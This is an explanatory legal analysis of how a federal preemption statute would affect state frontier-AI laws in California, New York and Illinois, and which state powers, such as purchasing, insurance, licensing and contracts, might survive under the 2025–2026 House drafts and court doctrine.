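# State Power over AI Developers under Federal Preemption: Purchasing, Insurance, Licensing and Other Exceptions

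## Federal preemption and the dispute over state AI laws

In the United States, federal law displaces state law when the two conflict. This is called preemption, and since 2025 it has been the main question in a dispute over artificial intelligence (AI). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the companies that build the most capable AI models, and other states regulate particular uses of AI. The White House and a number of lawmakers in Congress want federal law to override much of this state legislation, but as of early December 2026, no federal statute preempting state AI law is in force.

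If Congress does pass a preemption law, states will still buy software, supervise insurers, employ people, license doctors and lawyers, hear negligence suits and decide what companies may build on their land. A carve-out is any state power that a preemption measure leaves in place, through its text or through court doctrine. How much a carve-out matters depends on how preemption works and what the states stand to lose.

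### How federal law displaces state law

Federal preemption comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution. The clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow them even when state law conflicts. Courts recognise three ways a federal statute can displace a state rule.

Express preemption is preemption that Congress states in a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Act prevented state attorneys general from using consumer-protection statutes to police misleading fare advertisements. Those statutes covered every trade, but the Act still preempted their use against fare advertisements because the Court read "relating to" broadly.

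Even without an express preemption clause, courts infer conflict preemption where a state rule contradicts a federal law or obstructs its purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 car without an airbag sued the maker for negligence. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems for that model year, and the Court held that a verdict requiring airbags would have obstructed that policy. The federal statute contained a savings clause, a provision that preserves some state law, and the clause mentioned common-law liability, but the Court held that it did not prevent ordinary conflict preemption.

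Field preemption, the broadest form, applies when courts find that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that states may not add their own rules, even rules that agree with the federal ones. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime to break the federal rules on registration of foreign nationals, because Congress had occupied that field.

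The preemption dispute over AI is almost entirely about express preemption, because Congress has not enacted a general scheme for AI models that could occupy the field or that state laws could obstruct. The exact wording of any future statute will therefore matter a great deal. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers, but in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) the Supreme Court declined to apply that presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause.

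The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Its claim about presidents is well founded, because an executive order instructs federal officials and does not displace state law without a statute or treaty behind it. Its claim about agencies is less certain, because Congress can delegate to an agency the power to preempt state law by regulation. But Congress has not yet put any agency in charge of the most capable AI models.

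### Frontier developers and the three state laws

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

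The laws also target the same kind of risk, which they call catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

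California acted first with SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, reproduced in the legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). With each new frontier model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including models it has never released to customers.

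SB 53 requires all frontier developers, large or not, to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

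SB 53 sets no safety standard. The developer writes the framework, and the state can penalise the developer for departing from it. The law also defines an incident narrowly. Theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose stolen model has hurt nobody may not have to report the theft.

New York followed with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rewrite brought the Act close to California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. In places the wording is nearly the same, as in the statement of intent in the New York State Senate's text of the *RAISE Act*, which repeats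 a California finding that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours. But the final Act omits the third-party audits that earlier drafts required, along with whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and its first duties begin on 1 January 2027. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on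 the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Illinois also has something close to a registration rule. From 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part. The state can charge $1,000 for each day without one. The table draws on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

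| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days (24 hours if danger is imminent) | 72 hours (24 hours if danger is imminent) | 72 hours (24 hours if danger is imminent) |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
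| Filing with the state | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Federal attempts, 2025 to 2026

The first serious attempt at preemption came before any of these laws existed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Ted Cruz of Texas led Senate Republicans in rewriting the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

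In November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They wanted to add it to the defence policy bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it attracts provisions that could not pass alone. The final text, published in December, left preemption out.

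On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to use federal funding to put pressure on states. He also told his advisers to draft a statute for Congress. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. On 20 March 2026 the White House published the advisers' legislative framework, which asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. New York finished amending its Act a week later. The threat of preemption did not stop New York from legislating, although the final Act was milder than the version its legislature first passed.

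On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The suspension would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. They would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which puts the draft at 269 pages and reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, despite Trahan's involvement.

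Also in June, Trump signed an order setting up a government review of new frontier models. Latham & Watkins describes the review as voluntary, so a court could not find that a state law conflicts with it.

The Senate text went further on substance. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By then lawmakers had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, as Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. None that would preempt state AI law has been enacted.

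Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and are due to take control in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state AI laws will survive the election but that a federal standard will become more likely. The outgoing Congress sits until 3 January and could still act, but any bill it leaves unfinished will lapse and have to be reintroduced. After that, a preemption statute will need the support of Democratic majorities and, unless Congress overrides a veto, the signature of a Republican president. A moratorium on state AI laws with no federal standard, like the one proposed in 2025, looks very unlikely to pass. A bill that combines preemption with federal duties has better odds and would pose a greater challenge to the states.

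### One national rule or state protection

The case for a single national rule is that developers train a model once and sell it everywhere, so a California rule on training also shapes what a customer in Texas can buy. Fifty legislatures could impose different requirements, which small firms would find hardest to meet, and the largest states would in effect set policy for people who cannot vote there. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written for clients of the law firm Skadden, describes the Illinois Act as part of "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws".

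But "patchwork" overstates the differences among the frontier laws. Latham & Watkins calls the thresholds in the three statutes "materially identical" and says Illinois's law will not require significant new spending for more than a year from developers that already comply with the other two. The revenue threshold exempts small firms from the heavier duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework" without federal action. The patchwork complaint is stronger for state rules on chatbots, hiring software or synthetic media, where legislatures have borrowed less from one another.

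Still, the convergence is voluntary. A fourth state could adopt a lower computing threshold or a three-day audit cycle, and the other states could not stop it. The states evidently value uniformity within their own borders. SB 53 displaces city and county rules adopted on the same subject since the start of 2025, and the Illinois Act reserves regulation of frontier models to the state.

The states' main argument is that there is no federal rule for their laws to be uniform with. Pritzker made this argument when he signed the Illinois Act, saying that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", according to Capitol News Illinois. On this view, preempting state laws without replacing them amounts to deregulation.

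This argument was nearly decisive against the 2025 moratorium because the moratorium offered no federal duties in return. It is weaker against the 2026 drafts. The House draft would require audits twice as often as Illinois will, and Senate negotiators want a federal power, which no state has, to keep an unsafe model off the market. The disagreement then shifts to whether federal duties should be a floor that states may add to or a ceiling that they may not exceed, and whether Washington would enforce them. One safety group told Roll Call that the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

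Two of the state laws already make some room for a federal standard. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own rule. The version that the Illinois General Assembly adopted has a similar provision, but the federal rule must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a voluntary review would not qualify.

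### Durability and reach

Two measures, durability and reach, can be used to compare these statutes with the state powers that would outlast them. Durability is how well a power withstands court challenges, acts of Congress, federal funding pressure and repeal by the state itself. Reach is how much of a frontier developer's conduct the power can change, from one product it sells to the training of all its models.

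SB 53 has broad reach but is vulnerable to federal preemption. It covers each large developer's frontier models, including those the company uses only internally, though it mostly requires disclosure. One sentence in a federal statute could suspend it, a vulnerability recognized in the Act itself.

A measure of how durable state power is should include repeal and dilution by the states themselves, which happen more often than landmark court rulings. New York lost its audit requirement in negotiations between the governor and the legislature, without action by a court or federal agency. Even a constitutionally secure power is fragile if a governor can quietly trade it away.

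Suppose a state wants independent testers, with no financial stake in the developer, to examine every frontier model every six months for dangerous capabilities and ways around its safeguards. The state also wants frontier developers to report serious incidents promptly, say within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow.

Three states have already enacted the reporting half. California's law is in force, those of Illinois and New York take effect in January 2027, and all three share the same narrow definition of an incident. No state has enacted the testing half. Illinois comes closest by requiring an annual audit, but its auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the Act and its own framework, and could do so largely from documents without testing the model. California and New York require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. A state that required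 testing twice a year would be the first to break from the approach the three laws have converged on, which would give advocates of a national rule their strongest evidence.

Testing requirements can also affect a developer's conduct in other states more than incident-reporting requirements do. A developer can send an incident report to one state without changing anything it does elsewhere. But if a test required by one state reveals a serious flaw in a model, repairing it for customers there usually means repairing it for everyone. Testing requirements are also more vulnerable to preemption, because a law that requires tests of the model itself looks much more like one "targeting the development of AI models" than a law that requires a report after something has gone wrong.

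Under a statute like the House draft, the state probably could not impose the testing rule directly. It would have to get the same result as a customer, insurance supervisor, employer, licensing authority, litigant or landlord. In each role, it could bind a different set of companies. A purchase contract, for instance, binds only a developer that wants the state's business, and unless it is carefully drafted, it covers only the version of the model the state buys.

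## What the AI preemption texts leave to the states

Federal proposals to preempt state AI law grew narrower between May 2025 and November 2026. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. The main House bill of 2026 would bar state rules on three subjects, but with no end date, and would expressly leave states free to set terms for the AI they buy.

The table compares the five proposals with the clearest terms. Two of them, the December 2025 executive order and the March 2026 framework, are White House plans for a law, useful mainly as evidence of which state powers the administration is willing to leave in place.

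| Text | State law it would displace | State law it would leave | Purchasing, insurance or licensing named? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Laws limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | Laws that ease AI adoption; general laws that treat AI like comparable technology; cost-based fees; criminal provisions | Purchasing and licensing, but only where a state streamlines them | Ten years |
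| Executive order, section 8, December 2025 | State AI laws that conflict with the order's policy | Child safety; computing and data-centre infrastructure; state purchasing and use of AI | Purchasing | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | State AI laws that impose undue burdens; state regulation of AI development | General laws; zoning; a state's own use of AI | Purchasing | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, section 121, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model | General laws and common-law remedies; rules on deployment and what follows it | None | Three years |
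| FRONTIER Act, section 9, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | General laws; rules on use and deployment; protection of minors; state purchasing and use of AI | Purchasing | None |

None of the five preemption texts protects insurance supervision or professional licensing by name. An insurance commissioner or a medical board would have to rely on the exceptions for general laws and for the use of AI, or on older federal law such as the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which leaves the business of insurance mainly to the states.

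### The moratorium and the White House proposals

The moratorium had an exception for laws whose main purpose and effect was to speed up AI adoption by streamlining procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement. This would have covered a state law that made it easier for agencies to buy AI, but a state that required suppliers to submit to testing would have had to argue that its purchasing rule did not regulate AI systems.

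The exception for general laws was also narrow, because a state could apply a general requirement to AI only if it treated other technology with comparable functions the same way. The House version exempted provisions that carried a criminal penalty, which would have given legislatures a reason to criminalise conduct they might otherwise have punished with a fine.

Section 8 of the December 2025 order would leave more to the states. It directed the advisers drafting a preemption law not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, on computing and data-centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reform), or on state government purchasing and use of AI. These limits apply only to the advisers' proposal, so they do not bind Congress or restrict the order's other measures against state laws.

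The advisers' framework followed on 20 March 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes the seven priorities on which it asked Congress to act or refrain from acting. On preemption, the White House kept the purchasing exception and extended it to services that a state runs with AI, such as policing and public education. It also kept state power over zoning and over general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. But it proposed that states should not regulate AI development at all, and should not penalise developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. The second limit would weaken the general laws that the framework otherwise preserves, because many negligence claims against a developer would involve a third party's misuse.

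Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released her own draft two days earlier. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) finds that the two take a similar direction but differ on liability and preemption, so Republicans had not agreed on these issues.

### Section 121 and the line at deployment

The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026 put the White House's distinction between developing AI and using it into statutory language. Under section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), no state or local government could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The section would preserve general laws, common-law remedies and any law on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a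 model. Both the section and the draft's requirement of independent audits would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The power left to the states therefore depends on when development ends. The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it. This includes setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and evaluating whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for release. Deploying a model means making it "available for use, copying, or combination with other software".

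The draft defines "deploy" differently for its federal safety duties. There, a developer deploys a frontier model only by making it available to a third party, and giving a third party access in order to develop or assess the model does not count. Section 121 has neither limit. A state could therefore argue that a company deploys a model under section 121 as soon as it lets its own staff use it, and that the state can still regulate this internal use. The draft's wording supports that argument. A developer would reply, with support from the draft's stated purpose, that Congress cannot have meant to leave unreleased models to the states in a section written to take regulation of model development away from them.

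The three state frontier laws cover both the development of models and events after deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says section 121 could reach all three. The duty to assess catastrophic risk before release clearly concerns development. But the duty to report an incident involving a model already on the market concerns events after deployment, so a court could leave that duty in force while striking down the rest. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, among the laws the draft would affect.

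AB 2013 shows that the ban covers more developers than the federal duties offered in exchange. The draft defines frontier developers as only those companies that meet the computing threshold used in the state laws and have more than $50 million in annual revenue. But Section 121 covers the development of "any" model. A state could not write special rules for training a small hiring or medical model, even though the draft's frontier duties would not apply to it.

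This mismatch supports the criticism in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks its sweeping preemption makes it worse than no bill. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling". That is accurate for development, but the draft sets no ceiling for products on the market, because its exception for activities after deployment does not limit how strict a state may be.

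### Would a purchasing rule survive section 121?

Suppose a state legislature lets agencies buy a general-purpose model only from a developer that accepts four conditions. Independent testers must have examined the model before release. They must be able to re-examine the version in use every six months. The developer must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The developer must also accept the same testing for every frontier model it trains, including models it never sells.

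The six-monthly tests and the incident reports would probably survive preemption, because both duties apply after deployment and the state is already using the model. The developer could still object if the contract obliged it to retrain the model whenever testers found a flaw, because fine-tuning counts as development and anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the resulting version. The state could avoid that objection by reserving the right to stop using and paying for the product, and letting the company choose the repair.

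A state has a much weaker case for the condition about testing before release. The draft's definition of development includes evaluating a model against safety thresholds before deployment, so a statute that makes such evaluation a condition of sale could easily look like it is "specifically regulating" development. The case is weaker still for the condition on models the state never buys, except perhaps when the developer has released them to other customers, because a state could treat those models as deployed.

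The state could also argue that a statute instructing agencies what to buy regulates the agencies, and that a company unwilling to accept the terms can sell elsewhere. Whether courts accept this depends on the market-participant doctrine, under which a state acting as a buyer is not treated as a regulator. Another argument is that Section 121 covers a "law or regulation", and that these words should be read narrowly. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal boating statute displacing any state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not displace common-law claims. An agency that negotiated testing terms contract by contract, with no statute behind them, would have a stronger claim to fall outside the ban than a legislature that imposed them on every agency.

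The missing purchasing exception would weaken the state's case. The White House's order and framework had both already listed purchasing as something to preserve, so a developer could argue that the drafters knew of the exception and deliberately left it out. The state could answer that the ban never covered purchasing, so no exception was needed. Neither argument is decisive, and a cautious state would want the exception in the text.

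### The FRONTIER Act's three subjects

Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Obernolte presented it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

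Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces the line at deployment with a list. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning:

- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risk, or of the results of its tests for such risk;
- assessment, audit or certification by an outside body, where it relates to catastrophic risk;
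- reporting of safety or security incidents to any government body.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the sponsors targeted with the clause. The summary also helps to interpret the word "new", which could otherwise suggest that a law already in force, like California's, would survive. The better reading is that "new" means additional to the federal duties, although a sponsor's summary does not bind a court.

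Illinois would lose both its annual audit and its filing requirement, because the audit clause also covers any requirement that a developer obtain "registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection with developing or releasing a model. The incident clause is the broadest of the three because it covers safety incidents "involving an AI model", even if the model is not a frontier model and the harm is not catastrophic. It could cover a law requiring makers of a medical chatbot to report patient injuries to the state, unless the state managed to write the law as a rule for hospitals.

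Yet the list leaves out the most intrusive kind of regulation. A state law that forbade a company to release a model with a specified dangerous capability, or required it to secure its model weights against theft, would not obviously concern disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Read literally, the bill would let a state dictate a developer's safeguards even though the state could not ask the developer to describe them. A developer would argue that such a law obstructs the federal scheme, and might win, but it could not rely on the plain words of section 9. The list also omits whistleblower protection, so California could probably keep its own protections for employees who raise concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises Trahan and Obernolte's bill for its lack of a way for whistleblowers to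 report violations.

State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. They could opt in to receive audit and incident reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, compared with California's cap of $1 million per violation. They would have to notify the US attorney general, who could intervene. If the Justice Department sued first, states could not sue the same company for the same violation while the federal case was pending.

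#### The purchasing exception

Section 9 preserves state authority to adopt or enforce requirements "governing the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments". The exception for rules on the use and deployment of AI applies only if states impose no substantive duties on developers concerning development, training, evaluation or release. The purchasing exception has no such condition. A court would normally treat that difference as deliberate, so a state could make pre-release testing a term of sale, a power that section 121 put in doubt. It could also require incident reports from its suppliers, even though section 9 bars states from requiring them by general law.

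The exception's wording has two weaknesses for the states. First, it covers purchasing "by State governments", while the ban applies to states and their political subdivisions, so a developer could argue that the purchasing terms of counties, cities and school districts are not protected. Second, although a condition on the model an agency buys plainly governs purchasing, a condition on every model the supplier trains governs the supplier, and a developer would say that the state had put a general regulation into a contract.

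#### Later proposals

The Senate plan reported in September 2026 is harder to compare because public reporting covers only the negotiators' aims. If it broadly overrides state AI laws, its exceptions would matter more than those in the House bill. In October, Politico published a bill that the frontier developer Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic called the override wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

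Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to her statement on Targeted News Service. The July wording is therefore a guide to what the sponsors will accept, but the terms of section 9 may change before any vote.

### How courts read the exceptions

A savings clause can fail to protect the state law it mentions. In *Geier v. American Honda*, an airbag case, five Supreme Court justices held that the savings clause exempted negligence suits from the statute's express ban on differing state safety standards. But they also held that ordinary conflict preemption still applied, and the suit failed on that ground. The four dissenters thought the Court had found a conflict with a policy that the regulators had never clearly stated.

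The same two-step analysis applies to the FRONTIER Act. Its exceptions limit only "this section", meaning section 9, so the rest of the Act remains in force. Section 8 lets the secretary of commerce suspend the use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If a state contract required the developer to keep a suspended model running, the suspension would override the contract, even if a section 9 exception covered it.

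A more likely dispute would involve the federal rules on testing. If the Commerce Department deliberately let developers choose among several testing methods, and a state then bought only from companies that used one of them, a developer could cite *Geier*. The state would cite *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), in which the Court allowed a suit over a car with a lap-only seat belt. Federal rules had let carmakers choose the type of belt in that case too, but preserving the choice was not a significant federal objective. A state would therefore be most likely to lose where federal officials had explained why developers needed the choice.

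*American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) helps the states more. Frequent flyers sued the airline after it changed the terms for miles they had already earned. The Court held that the Airline Deregulation Act barred their claims under an Illinois consumer-fraud statute but allowed their claims for breach of contract. The federal ban covered state laws and other provisions "having the force and effect of law", and the airline had taken on its contractual duties voluntarily. The exception is limited to the bargain itself, so in *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014) the Court rejected a passenger's claim based on an implied duty of good faith, because Minnesota law imposed that duty whether or not the parties had agreed to it.

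By this reasoning, a developer that promises in a contract to run tests every six months cannot easily escape the promise by calling it state regulation. But both airline cases involved private parties. When the state is the customer and a statute sets the terms, the developer can argue that Congress preempted the statute. The wording of the federal ban also matters. The June draft covered a "law or regulation", while the FRONTIER Act covers any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement", and a court could read "other requirement" to include a standard contract term. The Act's purchasing exception is therefore more important, because without it the states would be worse off than under the June draft.

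The Supreme Court has recently read one preemption exception broadly. Federal law preempts state laws related to the prices, routes and services of trucking and freight brokers, but it preserves a state's "safety regulatory authority" with respect to motor vehicles. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II* (2026), a man badly injured when a truck hit his parked vehicle sued C.H. Robinson, the broker that had hired the trucking company. The broker argued that it owned no trucks and that a claim about its hiring had too little to do with them. The Court held that the exception covered the claim, so the suit could proceed. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011), the Court had also followed the plain wording of a savings clause, one that preserved state licensing laws.

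*Montgomery* gives a state some basis for reading "governing the procurement" of AI systems to include how the supplier tested the product, much as the safety exception included how the broker chose the truck. It offers less support for conditions on models the state never uses. The broker in *Montgomery* chose the truck that caused the injury, and a state would need a similar connection between the model and the product it buys, for instance by showing that the supplier built the product from an unreleased model.

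### The "undue burden" test

The White House framework would have Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. Neither House bill uses that standard, but it appeared earlier in a five-year version of the moratorium that Senators Cruz and Blackburn agreed on in late June 2025. That version would have spared general laws on matters such as child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's likeness, provided they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew her support almost immediately, and the deal collapsed.

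The objection to such a test is that the phrase has no settled meaning in preemption law. Courts have used it or similar language in other fields. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law that treats local and out-of-state business alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the justices disagreed about whether judges can weigh costs against benefits of different kinds. The Court used an undue burden test for abortion laws from 1992 until 2022, when it abandoned the test partly because lower courts could not apply it consistently.

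The objection holds for a statute that contains only the bare phrase, but Congress has used similar words successfully. The Consumer Product Safety Act preempts state safety standards that differ from federal ones but lets a state apply for an exemption. The Consumer Product Safety Commission may grant it if the state standard is significantly more protective and does not "unduly burden" interstate commerce. The Act lists what the commission must consider, including the cost and feasibility of compliance, the likelihood that other states will ask for the same exemption, and the need for a national standard. An expert agency therefore decides on one state rule at a time, before the state starts to enforce it.

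A preemption statute for AI could copy that design, but the framework did not propose one. Without it, each state law would go to court separately, and judges would have to decide what counts as a burden. The Illinois audit, for example, adds little burden at first for a developer that already complies with the other two state laws. But the developer could ask a court to add up the duties in all three states and to count the further states that might follow. The court's answer could then change when a fourth state acted, even though Illinois had not changed its law.

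## The market-participant doctrine

Under section 121 of the June 2026 House draft, a state that put testing terms into its AI contracts would have to rely on the market-participant doctrine. The name covers two doctrines. One exempts a state's own buying and selling from the limits the Commerce Clause places on state law when Congress has not acted. The other determines whether a federal statute that preempts state regulation also reaches the state's contracts. A purchasing rule can therefore be valid under the Commerce Clause and still be preempted by a federal statute.

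### Whether the Commerce Clause already bars state AI laws

The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts infer from it a limit on state law, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even when Congress has passed nothing. It bars a state from discriminating against out-of-state businesses to favour its own and, under the *Pike* test, from placing clearly excessive burdens on interstate commerce. Some courts also bar a state from regulating conduct wholly outside its borders.

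Writing for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that several state AI measures could fail on the last two grounds. Their examples included New York's RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, which covered any model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. A developer that had never dealt with a New York customer could be liable if someone else built a New York service on its model.

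The main obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever farmers raised them. A farmer could convert the whole farm, keep a separate herd for California or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that small AI developers lack those choices, because a developer that releases a model openly cannot keep it out of one state. They also point out that six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test. Four of the six thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden, based partly on compliance costs of $290 million to $348 million. Perault and Ramaswamy write that these four would have invalidated the law, but the justices would only have sent the case back for a lower court to apply the *Pike* test.

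The December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on Commerce Clause grounds. After a draft of the order leaked that November, Bullock (2025) called the a16z argument "legally meritless" as applied to the laws the draft named, in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*. He reads *Ross* to mean that a state law generally survives unless it purposely discriminates against out-of-state businesses, which these laws do not do. He thinks they would also survive *Pike*. In that case, the Court struck down a rule requiring Arizona cantaloupes to be packed in Arizona, and noted that the rule had nothing to do with safety. In his view, whether the RAISE Act's safety benefits justify its costs is a policy judgment for New York's legislature.

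Bullock has the stronger case on the frontier laws. They treat local and out-of-state developers alike, and the current versions exempt small companies from the heavier duties, which answers much of a16z's complaint about start-ups. But his reading of *Ross* gives *Pike* too small a role, and the rule against regulating out-of-state conduct still has some force. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that controlled the price of drug sales between companies outside the state if the drug eventually reached a Minnesota consumer. A New York rule on models that a California company uses only in its own offices would be open to a similar objection.

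### The state as trader

The dormant Commerce Clause limits states when they regulate. But when a state buys or sells on its own account, the Supreme Court lets it choose its trading partners much as a private company would. A purchasing rule can therefore usually avoid the dispute over *Ross*.

Maryland paid scrap processors a bounty for each abandoned car they destroyed, but demanded more proof of ownership from processors outside the state. In *Hughes v. Alexandria Scrap* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed this because Maryland had entered the market and was deciding how to spend its own money. During a cement shortage in 1978, South Dakota's state-owned plant served the state's residents first. A Wyoming concrete maker that had relied on the plant for twenty years had to cut production, but the Court ruled for South Dakota, five to four, in *Reeves v. Stake* (1980).

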